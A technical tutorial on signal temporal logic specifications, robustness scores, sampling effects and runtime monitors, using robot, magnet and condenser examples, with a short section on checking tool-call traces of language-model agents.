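A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next, controls the competition's model of a steam condenser. The requirement, called SC, is

G[30,35](87 ≤ pressure ∧ pressure ≤ 87.5).

The formula requires the pressure to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last 5 s of a 35 s run. It sets no limit for the first 30 s, so a dangerous peak at 10 s would not violate it. An engineer who cares about such peaks has to add a second formula with wider limits for the whole run.

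NNx is a second requirement for the magnet, with the reference held between 1.95 and 2.05. It joins three formulas with "and":

- F[0,1](Pos > 3.2)
- F[1,1.5](G[0,0.5](1.75 < Pos < 2.25))
- G[2,3](1.825 < Pos < 2.175)

The magnet must rise above position 3.2 at some point in the first second, then stay within 0.25 of position 2 for half a second, starting between 1 s and 1.5 s, and remain within 0.175 of position 2 from 2 s to 3 s. These requirements have horizons of 1 s, 2 s and 3 s, so a 3 s recording is enough to decide the whole formula.

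A run violates NNx if it fails any of the three parts, but failing the first part need not be bad. That part requires the magnet's position to rise above 3.2, which is a large overshoot when the reference is near 2. A controller that moved the magnet smoothly to position 2 would therefore violate NNx. The formula describes the shape of one particular response, so an engineer should check which part failed before treating a violation as a fault.

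Maler doubts that a set of formulas can fully define good behaviour for a physical system. He writes that engineers have intuitions about the shape of certain curves and the values of certain measurements, but typically have no list of requirements that covers every situation.

### Common mistakes

Swapping F and G changes the settling pattern into a recovery pattern. F[0,2] G[0,1] p requires a full second of p that begins within 2 s. G[0,1] F[0,2] p only requires that, at every moment of the next second, p holds at some point in the following 2 s, so a single instant of p at 1.5 s is enough. The magnet that drifted out at 12.1 s violates NN but would satisfy the swapped version. Every run that satisfies the correct pattern also satisfies the swapped one, so this mistake can miss violations but cannot create false ones. Comparing horizons does not reveal the mistake, because both patterns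 have a horizon of 3 s.

Another mistake is to measure every interval from the start of the run. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains "always" over [t₁,t₂] as meaning that the condition holds for t between t₁ and t₂. This is correct for a formula such as SC, which a monitor evaluates from time 0. Inside another temporal operator, however, the interval is measured from the time at which the outer operator evaluates the inner formula. Suppose an engineer wants a robot that comes too close in the first 4 s to be at least 3 m away at some point between 5 s and 6 s, and writes G[0,4](d<2 → F[5,6] d≥3). If the distance falls below 2 m at 3 s, this formula checks the distance between 8 s and 9 s. The horizon does help here, because it is 10 s and the engineer expected 6 s. A correct version is F[0,4](d<2) → F[5,6](d≥3), where neither operator is inside the other.

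Missing brackets cause a similar problem. By the usual convention, "always" applies only to what immediately follows it, so G[0,4] d<2 → F[0,2] d≥3 means "if the robot is too close for the whole of the first 4 s, it backs away within 2 s". Run B satisfies this formula even though the robot backed away too late, because the robot starts 4 m away. Manganaris and colleagues give an example with the same problem. Their robot must never enter a busy conference room, but without brackets the formula only means that if the room is always busy, the robot is not in it at the start.

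### When the trigger never occurs

An implication is true whenever its first part is false. A run in which the robot never comes within 2 m therefore satisfies the robot requirement *vacuously*, even if the controller would have backed away badly.

The competition's engine model shows how common this can be. When the throttle jumps within 0.05 s from below 8.8 to above 40, or the reverse, an error signal must stay below 0.008 in absolute value from 1 s to 5 s afterwards. The requirement covers jumps between 11 s and 50 s. In the competition's runs, the throttle has ten constant segments of 5 s each, with values from 0 up to 61.2. If a test draws each value independently and uniformly from that range, the chance of a large enough jump is about 10% at each segment boundary. Seven boundaries fall between 11 s and 50 s, so about half of all runs contain no such jump and pass without testing the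 controller's response.

This formula also has a horizon of 55 s, longer than the model's minimum simulation time of 51 s. The runs are still long enough because the last boundary is at 45 s and the response to it ends by 50 s. They would be too short if the inputs could jump at 49 s.

Some requirements have a trigger that is hard to satisfy. One of the competition's formulas for a car, (G[0,30] ω<3000) → (G[0,4] v<35), limits the speed v in the first 4 s, but only if the engine speed ω stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 s. A run passes, however fast the car goes, if the engine reaches 3,000 revolutions per minute at any point during those 30 s.

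To check for vacuity, an engineer can write the trigger as a separate formula and evaluate it on the same runs. For the robot, this formula is F[0,4] d<2. Suppose it holds in 50 of 1,000 runs, and the robot fails to back away in time in 10 of those 50. The violation probability is then about 1% for the starting positions used in the test. But the controller fails in 20% of the runs where the robot comes too close, so the violation probability could be much higher in a more crowded room.

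The check matters even more when there are no violations. A test with no violations in 1,000 runs gives 95% confidence that the violation probability is below about 0.3%. If the trigger occurred in only 50 of those runs, the failure rate when it occurs could be up to about 6% at the same confidence level. If the trigger never occurred, the runs provide no evidence about the response. This may happen because a threshold in the formula is wrong, or because the inputs never bring the system into the situation of interest. In the second case, the engineer can sample inputs that cause the trigger more often, but should then report the result as a failure rate for those inputs.

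### How well people read and write temporal formulas

Supporters of temporal logic often argue that people can read its formulas and judge whether they are right. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims and found that none had tested them on anyone but the authors. They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods, the use of mathematics to specify and verify systems.

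The participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 of 60 cases. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Participants preferred the English text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. They tended to accept specifications as valid, and when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident in their right and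 wrong answers.

This task was harder than reading a formula and checking one run, because participants had to consider every plan that the formula allows. The game was also new to everyone, and only 13 participants counted as familiar with formal methods. The result is therefore weak evidence about how experienced engineers perform on a system they know. The tendency to accept a faulty specification is still a concern, because the review is meant to find faults.

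In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the simpler skills of reading and writing formulas in ordinary linear temporal logic. They began after they heard a roboticist introducing the logic make a mistake that nobody in the audience corrected. They first surveyed 90 students to identify possible misunderstandings, then tested for these in three more groups.

| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
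|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met the logic before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common writing error was leaving out an "always". In the robot requirement, this would leave d<2 → F[0,2] d≥3, which checks only time 0, so Run B would pass. Some people also misread F G red, which means that a light eventually stays red forever. They thought the light had to stay red from the first moment it turned red, but the formula allows it to flicker before it stays red. The English was sometimes ambiguous too. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is on now or later, or that it must change from off to on.

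A follow-up study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 answers from four groups over three years. Even in a group of 24 made up mostly of people attending a research symposium on temporal logics for finite traces, about 34% of the formulas they wrote were wrong. One question was whether G F p and F G p are equivalent on a finite trace. They are, because both mean that p is true in the last state, so someone who tests a formula only under finite-trace rules could swap the two operators without noticing.

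These studies tested mostly students, on unbounded operators, so the error rates do not transfer directly to STL. They suggest, however, that a second reader is not enough to catch a wrong formula. Siu and colleagues propose showing example runs next to each specification, and Greenman and colleagues suspect that asking for one satisfying and one violating trace would have prevented some of their participants' errors. Neither group tested its proposal, but both are easy to follow. Run A and Run B are such a pair for the robot requirement, and checking a formula against them exposes the missing "always" and the missing brackets.

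### Event traces of language-model agents

A run can also be a sequence of discrete events, as it is for language-model agents. In these programs, a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a file reader. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant specification language for verifying these agents. Their traces are usually indexed by event instead of by seconds, and the specifications often use the unbounded operators of linear temporal logic on finite traces.

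*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step of an agent as a tool name, its arguments, the result and the position in the trace. Its atoms are statements about these records, such as "the agent called search with the query foo", and ordinary program code checks whether they are true. For example, the rule G(search → F cite) requires every search to have a citation at some later point. One citation at the end is enough for any number of searches, and an agent that never searches satisfies the rule vacuously. A separate example therefore also requires the agent to search before answering and to read a file.

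The same rules can block a tool call that would definitely violate one of them. Rules with "eventually" have to wait until the run ends. The tests covered seven language models on 12 kinds of task, with 360 runs per model in each setting. Blocking a call with a warning, but allowing it if the agent repeated it, improved compliance in five of the seven models. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst of the three settings for four models, because it left the agent no chance to recover.

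Code can check whether an agent called a tool more easily than whether it greeted a customer warmly. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a language model to label atomic propositions of the second kind and a temporal logic algorithm to reason about time. Small models used this way matched or outperformed leading models that judged the whole record alone. Language models reasoned about time less accurately as the relevant events lay further apart and as the number of rules grew. The verdict still depends on the labels, so if the labelling model mistakes a curt greeting for a warm one, the algorithm will reach the wrong conclusion.

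The system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) computes each atom from the current event and the session's stored state, so its rules can use arithmetic, such as a limit on total spending. Some requirements need a richer language. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that limiting the rate of false alarms over a moving window requires counting, which true-or-false temporal logic does not provide directly.

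*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a study of recorded agent runs, concludes that a detailed trace matters no less to useful monitoring than an expressive specification language. If the trace shows that an agent sent an email but not to whom, no formula can check whether confidential data left the company.

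## Robustness as a measure of how far a run is from violation

A yes-or-no verdict is the same for a robot that backs away to 3.2 m just in time and one that backs away to 10 m. It is also the same for a run that misses the 3 m mark by a centimetre and one that ends in a collision. Robustness, written ρ, is a number that distinguishes these cases. If ρ is positive, the run satisfies the formula, and if it is negative, the run violates it. The size of ρ shows how much the run could change without changing the verdict.

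*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) motivates the robustness score with a requirement much like the robot's, that if a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Two of the paper's signals satisfy it, but a little noise is enough to make one of them fail. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) restates the score for signal temporal logic and adds a second score for timing.

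### Computing ρ from the atoms

The margin of an atom f(x) ≥ c is the amount by which f(x) exceeds c. If the distance d is 3.2 m, the atom d ≥ 3 has a margin of 0.2, and if d is 2.5 m, the margin is −0.5. The margin of a larger formula follows from the margins of its parts.

| Formula | ρ at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ c | f(x(t)) − c |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ) at t |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) at t |
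| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) at t |
| φ → ψ | the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) at t |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ) between t+a and t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ) between t+a and t+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the largest value, over all t′ between t+a and t+b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t′ and the smallest ρ(φ) from t up to but not including t′ |

"And" takes the minimum of its parts' robustness because it fails as soon as its weaker part fails. "Always" is an "and" over many moments, so it also takes a minimum. "Or" and "eventually" need only one success, so they take a maximum. In continuous time, a signal may approach a lower or upper bound without reaching it, so the exact definition replaces the minimum with the greatest lower bound and the maximum with the least upper bound.

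An "until" formula can be satisfied at any moment t′ in its interval, and the score for each t′ is the smallest of the second condition's margin at t′ and the first condition's margins before t′. For example, (d≥1) U[0,2] (d≥3) can be evaluated from 2 s in Run A, where the distances at 2, 3 and 4 s are 1.5, 1.2 and 3.2 m. The score is −1.5 for t′ = 2 s and −1.8 for t′ = 3 s. At 4 s, d≥3 has a margin of 0.2, and the smallest earlier margin of d≥1 is also 0.2, so the score is 0.2. The formula's score is the highest of the three, 0.2. In Run B, the distance at 4 s is 2.5 m and the highest score is −0.5.

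### The scores of Run A and Run B

The robot requirement is G[0,4](d<2 → F[0,2] d≥3). Since d<2 is equivalent to ¬(d≥2), the robustness of the implication is the larger of d−2, which is positive if the robot is not too close, and the largest value of d−3 over the next 2 s, which is positive if the robot backs away in time. The robustness of the whole requirement is the smallest of these results over the five starting times.

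| Start (s) | A: d−2 | A: largest d−3 within 2 s | A: larger of the two | B: d−2 | B: largest d−3 within 2 s | B: larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | **0.2** | −0.5 | −0.5 | **−0.5** |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Run A has ρ = +0.2 and Run B has ρ = −0.5. In both runs, the obligation that begins at 2 s determines the score. Run A meets it with the 3.2 m reading at 4 s, which is 0.2 m more than necessary. Run B would have passed if the robot had been 0.5 m farther away either at 2 s, because it would not have been too close, or at 4 s, because it would then have met the obligation.

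### Why the sign and the size can be trusted

The first theorem about ρ is that its sign gives the verdict. The proof works through the formula from the inside.

- *Atoms.* A positive margin means that f(x) is above c, so the atom is true. A negative margin means that it is false.
- *Negation.* Changing the sign of ρ matches the change of verdict.
- *"And" and "or".* The smaller of two numbers is positive only if both are, so both parts are true. If it is negative, at least one part is false. "Or" works the same way with the larger number.
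- *Temporal operators.* "Always" and "eventually" apply the same reasoning to all the moments in their interval. A positive score for "until" means that some t′ exists at which ψ is true and before which φ is true throughout.

A score of exactly zero is inconclusive. At 1 s in both runs, the distance is 3 m, so d≥3 is true and d>3 is false, but both atoms have a margin of 0. Donzé and Maler count zero as positive and write that the sign of ρ always equals the verdict. This fails at zero because ¬φ also scores zero, so φ and ¬φ would both hold. Fainekos and Pappas claim only that a positive score implies satisfaction and a negative score implies violation. When ρ is 0, a monitor for the sampling loop should evaluate the formula using Boolean semantics.

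The second theorem concerns the size of ρ. If a run has a nonzero score ρ, and a second run's atom margins differ from the first's by at most ε at every moment, where ε < |ρ|, then both runs have the same verdict.

The proof uses the fact that no operation in the table can enlarge a difference. Negating two numbers does not move them further apart, and if two numbers each change by at most ε, so do their minimum and maximum. The score of the second run therefore lies between ρ−ε and ρ+ε. Both ends of this range have the same sign as ρ, so the result follows from the first theorem.

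For Run A, this means that all seven readings could be wrong by 0.19 m at once and the robot would still pass. An error of 0.21 m at 4 s alone would be enough to reverse the verdict. The theorem also covers changes to the formula. Raising the 3 m threshold to 3.1 m lowers that atom's margin by 0.1 m, so Run A would still pass.

### When a margin is a distance

Margins are in the units of the atom, which are not always those of the state. Donzé and Maler use the atom x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 ≥ 0. At the point (1, 1) its margin is 1, but the nearest point on the boundary is 1/√5, or about 0.45, away. Multiplying the inequality by 100 would raise the margin to 100 but would not change the distance.

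Turning a margin into a distance requires a limit on how fast f can change with the state. The function f is Lipschitz continuous if, for some constant K, moving the state by a distance δ never changes f by more than Kδ. If this holds for every atom and K is the largest of their constants, then any run whose state always stays within some fixed distance less than |ρ|/K of the recorded state has the same verdict. *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (2023) proves operator by operator, including for "until", that ρ is Lipschitz continuous if the atoms are. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) gives the same result for continuous-time signals, measuring the distance between two signals as their largest difference at any moment.

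For the robot, K is 1, because an error of 0.1 m in d changes both margins by 0.1. For the levitating magnet, K depends on which signals can be wrong. Its atom compares |Pos−Ref| with the tolerance 0.005 + 0.03|Ref|. If only the position can be off by δ, the margin changes by at most δ. If the reference can also be off by δ, the margin can change by δ + δ + 0.03δ = 2.03δ. A score of 0.02 is therefore enough to cover position errors of up to almost 0.02 when the reference is exact, but only errors of up to about 0.0098 in each signal when both can be wrong.

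Fainekos and Pappas instead define the margin of an atom as the distance from the state to the boundary of the region where the atom is true, with a minus sign outside the region. For a linear inequality such as x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 ≥ 0, the monitor only has to divide the left-hand side by the length of the coefficient vector, here √5. For a general convex region, it has to solve a small optimisation problem at each sample. With these margins, the second theorem applies directly to distances in the state.

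### The exact distance and the computed score

The second theorem guarantees a safe distance, but the true distance may be larger. Fainekos and Pappas therefore distinguish two quantities. The *robustness degree* is the distance from a run to the nearest signal with the opposite verdict, with a minus sign if the run violates the formula. Its absolute value is the radius of the widest tube around the run in which every signal gets the same verdict. The *robustness estimate* ρ is the number that the recursive rules return.

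For a finite run, one could calculate the robustness degree by listing every combination of true and false atoms over all samples and keeping those that satisfy the formula. For the robot, each sample is below 2 m, between 2 m and 3 m, or at least 3 m, so seven samples give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. At 100 samples a second, the 601 samples give about 10²⁸⁷ combinations. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) describes the robustness degree as hard to evaluate and uses the recursive score instead.

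Fainekos and Pappas prove that, with their distance-based atoms, ρ never exceeds the robustness degree in absolute value. ρ can therefore understate how far a run is from the opposite verdict, but cannot overstate it. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) defines atoms the same way and also uses ρ as a bound that is feasible to compute.

In one of their examples, a signal stays at 0 and must always lie in the interval (−1, 2) or in (−2, 1). Together the intervals cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal would have to move by 2 to violate the requirement. However, each interval ends only 1 away from the signal, so both atoms have a margin of 1 and ρ = 1. A signal that falls just below −1 leaves the first interval but is still inside the second, which the recursive rules do not take into account because they score each atom separately.

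The gap also occurs for violating runs, where "and" causes it. Suppose a robot at the point (0, 0) has to be at least 3 m east and at least 3 m north. Each atom has a margin of −3, so ρ = −3. The nearest point that satisfies both is (3, 3), about 4.24 m away.

With "until", the recursive rules can give ρ = 0 for a run that is far from violation. In another example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal must stay in [1, 2] until it enters [0, 1). The run has two samples, 1 and 0.5, and its robustness degree is 0.5. The rules give ρ = 0 because the first sample lies on the border between the two intervals and has a margin of 0 for both. A small decrease at that sample would move the signal from the first interval into the second, and the formula would still hold. The formula "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0" is an extreme case. No signal can violate it, so its robustness degree is infinite, yet ρ is 0 when x is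 0.

Fainekos and Pappas prove that the two quantities agree for satisfied formulas that apply only "and" and "always" to atoms or negated atoms, and for violated formulas that apply only "or" and "eventually" to them. The steam condenser requirement, G[30,35](87 ≤ pressure ∧ pressure ≤ 87.5), uses only "and" and "always", so ρ is the exact distance to violation for every run that satisfies it. ρ cannot exceed 0.25 because the permitted pressure band is 0.5 wide.

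The robot requirement mixes the operators, so neither result covers it, but robustness and distance still agree for both runs. In Run A, lowering one reading by slightly more than 0.2 m causes a violation, and the second theorem rules out a closer violating run. In Run B, raising the reading at 4 s by 0.5 m makes the run pass.

### Robustness in time

A run can satisfy a requirement with a comfortable margin in its values but almost none in its timing. Suppose a robot has 10 s to reach a distance of 3 m, written F[0,10] d≥3, and the largest distance it reaches in that time is 3.4 m in each of three runs. All three runs have ρ = 0.4, even if they reach 3 m at different times.

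| When d ≥ 3 is true | ρ | Left time robustness | Right time robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s to 9 s | 0.4 | 7 s | 7 s |
| 5 s to 5.2 s | 0.4 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| 9.5 s to 14 s | 0.4 | 0.5 s | 4.5 s |

Donzé and Maler introduced time robustness to distinguish such runs. For a single atom at time t, the left time robustness is how long the atom has had its current truth value, and the right time robustness is how long it will keep that value. Both get a minus sign if the atom is false. The time robustness of a larger formula is computed from these numbers with the same minimum and maximum rules as ρ.

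The corresponding theorem is about events, the moments when an atom changes between true and false. If the left time robustness is s, delaying events by less than |s| cannot change the verdict. The right time robustness gives the same guarantee for moving events earlier. In the third run of the table, d≥3 has been true for 0.5 s when the deadline arrives, so the robot could have been up to half a second slower. In the second run, the whole visit could come several seconds later, but delaying only its start by 0.2 s would erase it.

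Run A has no time to spare, because the robot gets back to 3 m exactly at its 4 s deadline. Returning one sample later would be a violation, as in Run B.

The guarantee depends on which time shifts it covers. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) distinguishes between delaying all parts of a signal equally and delaying each part by a different amount. If two cars cross a junction one after the other, delaying both by 3 s leaves the gap between them unchanged, but delaying only the first could cause a collision. The tolerance for equal shifts is easier to compute, but it is only an upper bound on the tolerance for unequal ones, so it can overstate how safe a system is against delays.

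Left and right time robustness also don't cover runs in which some events come early and others late. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) gives an example of such a case with the formula "p or q", where moving p one step earlier and q two steps later changes the verdict. The paper defines a combined score that allows each atom to move in either direction.

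Shifting a finite run in time also requires states from before the recording starts or after it ends. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the first or last recorded value for these missing states. This carries the same risk as extending a short run by repeating its last state.

Donzé and Maler combine both kinds of robustness by asking how much delay a run tolerates if it must also keep a margin of c in its values. Suppose the robot reaches 3 m at 8 s, moves away at 0.5 m/s, and has a deadline of 10 s. If it only has to reach 3 m by the deadline, it can be delayed by 2 s. If it must reach 3.5 m, it can be delayed by 1 s, and if it must reach 4 m, it can't be delayed at all. In the 4 m case c is 1, which is the ordinary ρ of the run.

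### What happens between samples

The scores for Run A and Run B each come from seven readings, but the robot keeps moving between readings. If we know a limit on how fast the atom margins change, we can draw conclusions about the continuous signal.

If no margin changes by more than L per second and samples are Δ seconds apart, each margin always stays within LΔ/2 of its value at the nearest sample, because that sample is at most Δ/2 seconds away. By the reasoning behind the second theorem, a step-shaped signal that always has the value of the nearest sample then has a score within LΔ/2 of the continuous signal's score. If the formula uses only "always" and "eventually" and its time bounds are multiples of Δ, the step-shaped signal has the same score as the samples. The verdict on the samples therefore also holds for the continuous signal whenever |ρ| is larger than LΔ/2.

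The condition on the time bounds is necessary because, when a window starts or ends between two samples, the sample nearest to a moment inside the window may lie outside it. "Until" has a similar problem, which Fainekos and Pappas handle by requiring the first part of the formula to hold also at the moment when the second part becomes true. Their own bound, LΔ, is twice as large and covers every moment within Δ of a sample.

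If the distance to the obstacle changes by at most 2 m/s and the samples are 1 s apart, the threshold is 2 × 1/2 = 1 m. Run A scores only 0.2, so its pass does not carry over. In fact, the continuous run must violate the requirement:

1. At 2 s the distance is 1.5 m. At 1.85 s it was therefore at most 1.8 m, so the robot was already too close and had to be back at 3 m by 3.85 s.
2. At 3 s the distance is 1.2 m. By 3.85 s it can have grown to at most 2.9 m.
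3. Between 2 s and 3 s the distance cannot rise above 2.35 m, because it has to be back at 1.2 m at 3 s.

The samples miss this violation because the first reading below 2 m comes at 2 s, so the robot appears to have until 4 s. A margin of 0.2 would carry over only if Δ were below 0.2 s. Sampling more often can also change the score itself. With a reading every 0.1 s, the monitor would report a violation here.

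The verdict can depend on how a monitor fills the gaps between samples. Donzé and Maler connect the samples with straight lines. On the seven readings of Run A, this gives ρ = −0.2 instead of +0.2, because the robot is 1.8 m away at 1.8 s and only 2.8 m away at 3.8 s. Two correct monitors can therefore disagree on the same recording, so any reported score should come with the interpretation used.

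The threshold is sufficient but not necessary. Run B's score of −0.5 is also below 1 m in magnitude, but its violation is certain because the robot is too close at 2 s and the distance, which changes by at most 2 m/s, cannot rise above 2.85 m before 4 s.

Fainekos and Pappas apply their bound to the signal sin t + sin 2t, with a requirement that has the same structure as the robot's. The signal never changes faster than 3 per second, so with samples 0.2 s apart the bound is 0.6. The score on the samples is about 0.74, which exceeds the bound, so the continuous signal satisfies the requirement. Because the time bounds in the formula are not multiples of the sampling step, they first make the formula stricter by shortening each "eventually" interval and lengthening each "always" interval by Δ at each end. They also require Δ to be less than a third of the shortest interval.

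A second example adds noise of up to 0.1 to the signal. The noise alone can make two readings differ by up to 0.2, however close together they are, so the bound becomes 3Δ + 0.2. Sampling faster reduces the first term but not the second.

The limit L has to come from knowledge of the system, such as the top speed of the robot and of anything it might hit. Fainekos and Pappas describe ways of estimating L from the system's equations or from recorded values, but warn that an estimate from the equations can be far too conservative to use. No such limit exists for a margin that jumps. The levitating magnet's error, for example, jumps whenever its reference does.

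If the sampling step is too large, an interval may contain no samples. In an example by Fainekos and Pappas, the samples are 0.5 s apart and end at 2 s, and the formula is G[2.2,4.2] p. No sample falls inside the interval, so the "always" formula counts as satisfied. Its score is the minimum of an empty set, which is plus infinity by convention. An "eventually" formula over an empty interval scores minus infinity and counts as violated. An infinite score on a formula with ordinary atoms is therefore a reason to check the recording.

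### FalCAuN's unconfirmed violations

These problems affected results in the 2026 falsification competition. FalCAuN, one of the tools, divides inputs and outputs into discrete steps and values, learns an automaton that approximates the system, and searches the automaton for a violation. It evaluates the temporal formulas on those steps. In its competition settings, the steps lasted 5 s for the model of five cars driving in a line and 2 s for the car with automatic transmission, while the competition's sampling step was 0.01 s.

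The organisers re-ran the inputs that each team had submitted to check whether they violated the requirements. Khandait and colleagues report that this validation did not confirm some of FalCAuN's results, because the tool ignores what happens between its observation points. They mention formulas of the form F φ as an example. If φ is false at every observation point but true for a moment in between, FalCAuN reports a violation although the run satisfies the formula. For a formula of the form G φ, the tool can miss a real violation if φ is false only between observation points.

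One result that the validation did not confirm was for the requirement G[0,65] F[0,30] G[0,5](y₅−y₄ ≥ 8), where y₄ and y₅ are the positions of the last two of the five cars. The current version of FalCAuN can also use the largest and smallest values between observation points. According to the report, this removes the discrepancy only if the formula has no nested temporal operators, and this one has three. The organisers had expected such failures to some degree. FalCAuN also cannot handle formulas with very short time limits. To check F[0,0.05], for example, its steps would have to last at most 0.05 s.

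## Building a monitor from a formula

An offline monitor checks a run after it has ended and, as Maler points out, may go back and forth through the recording. An online monitor has to check the run sample by sample while it is still in progress. In both cases, a more complex system slows down the simulation but not the check.

### Evaluating a complete run

The offline procedure fills in a table with one row per sample and one column per subformula.

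1. Find out when the monitor needs each subformula. It needs the whole formula only at 0 s. If it needs G[a,b] φ or F[a,b] φ between times s and e, it needs φ between s+a and e+b.
2. Fill in the atoms from the recorded values.
3. Fill in each larger subformula from its parts, until the whole formula has a value at 0 s.

For the robot requirement G[0,4](d<2 → F[0,2] d≥3), the monitor needs the implication from 0 s to 4 s and the atom d≥3 from 0 s to 6 s. Run B gives this table:

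| Time (s) | d (m) | d<2 | d≥3 | F[0,2] d≥3 | d<2 → F[0,2] d≥3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1.5 | yes | no | no | **no** |
| 3 | 1.2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | 2.5 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | 3.5 | | yes | | |
| 6 | 4 | | yes | | |

"Always" requires a yes in all five rows of the last column, so the no at 2 s makes the run a violation.

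The same table can hold robustness scores instead of yes and no. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) describes an existing algorithm of this kind, DP-TALIRO. The algorithm starts at the last sample and works backwards, because temporal operators refer to later samples. In the paper's example, a signal has the values 3, 11, −2 and −3 at 0, 5, 7 and 10 s, and the formula is (x≥0) U[4,9] ¬(x≥10). The score at 0 s is 3. At 7 s and 10 s, no samples fall 4 to 9 s later, so the score is minus infinity.

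Those two entries are harmless because the score at 0 s doesn't depend on them. If a run ends before the horizon, missing samples can change the result, so an offline monitor should check the length of the run before filling in any values.

Koll and colleagues give the amount of computation as proportional to n·m·c, where n is the number of samples, m is the number of subformulas and c is the largest number of samples in any interval. At 100 samples a second, the robot's "eventually" covers 201 samples, and the monitor must evaluate it at 401 starting times. The monitor therefore checks readings about 80,600 times for this one operator in a 6 s run. The sliding-window algorithm described below removes the factor c.

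### Rewriting the formula after each sample

An online monitor can store its progress in the formula itself. After each sample, it replaces the formula with what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. With one sample a second, the rules are:

| Formula | What remains after the current sample |
|---|---|
| atom | true or false |
| ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ | the same combination of what remains of the parts |
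| G[0,b] φ | (what remains of φ) ∧ G[0,b−1] φ |
| F[0,b] φ | (what remains of φ) ∨ F[0,b−1] φ |
| φ U[0,b] ψ | (what remains of ψ) ∨ ((what remains of φ) ∧ φ U[0,b−1] ψ) |

If b is 0, only the remainder of φ is left, or the remainder of ψ for "until". If a "G" or "F" interval starts later than 0, both of its bounds decrease by one step. The monitor then simplifies the result, for example by reducing "true ∧ φ" to φ and "false ∧ φ" to false. The run satisfies the requirement if the whole formula becomes true and violates it if the formula becomes false.

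Let R stand for d<2 → F[0,2] d≥3. On Run B, the robot requirement changes as follows, with each interval counted from the next sample:

| After the sample at | d (m) | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | G[0,4] R |
| 0 s | 4 | G[0,3] R |
| 1 s | 3 | G[0,2] R |
| 2 s | 1.5 | F[0,1] d≥3 ∧ G[0,1] R |
| 3 s | 1.2 | d≥3 ∧ F[0,1] d≥3 ∧ R |
| 4 s | 2.5 | false |

At 2 s the robot is too close, which adds an obligation to be at least 3 m away within two samples. At 3 s that obligation requires d≥3 at the next sample, and the second close reading adds another obligation with a deadline one second later. The 2.5 m reading at 4 s fails the first obligation, so the formula becomes false. In Run A the reading at 4 s is 3.2 m, which meets both obligations and does not trigger R, so the formula becomes true.

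How well a monitor simplifies its formula determines how many obligations it keeps and how soon it reports a violation. At 100 samples a second, a robot that stays within 2 m for one second adds 100 obligations. Meeting the earliest deadline also meets all the later ones, so a monitor that applies this rule keeps only the earliest obligation. A monitor that applies only the rules for "and" and "or" keeps all 100. It also doesn't detect that no reading can satisfy d<2 ∧ d≥3, so it reports the violation one sample late. The verdict still arrives by the horizon, because every sample shortens the intervals.

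Rewriting works for other bounded languages too. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) mentions it as an existing way to monitor yes-or-no satisfaction in a related logic.

Chalupa and colleagues transform the formula only once, before the run starts. Their procedure, pastification, turns a formula about a bounded future into one about the past, which a monitor can evaluate from the samples it already has. For the robot, the past-time version at 6 s requires that at every moment in the last 4 s, if d was below 2 m two seconds earlier, then d has reached at least 3 m since. A monitor can confirm this version only at 6 s, two seconds after rewriting confirms Run A.

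### Automata with three verdicts

Rewriting happens during the run. An engineer can instead compute every possible remainder in advance and turn each one into a state of an automaton, which moves from state to state as the samples arrive. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, whose three verdicts are satisfied, violated and undecided, build such an automaton for linear temporal logic in four steps:

1. Translate both φ and ¬φ into automata that read infinite runs.
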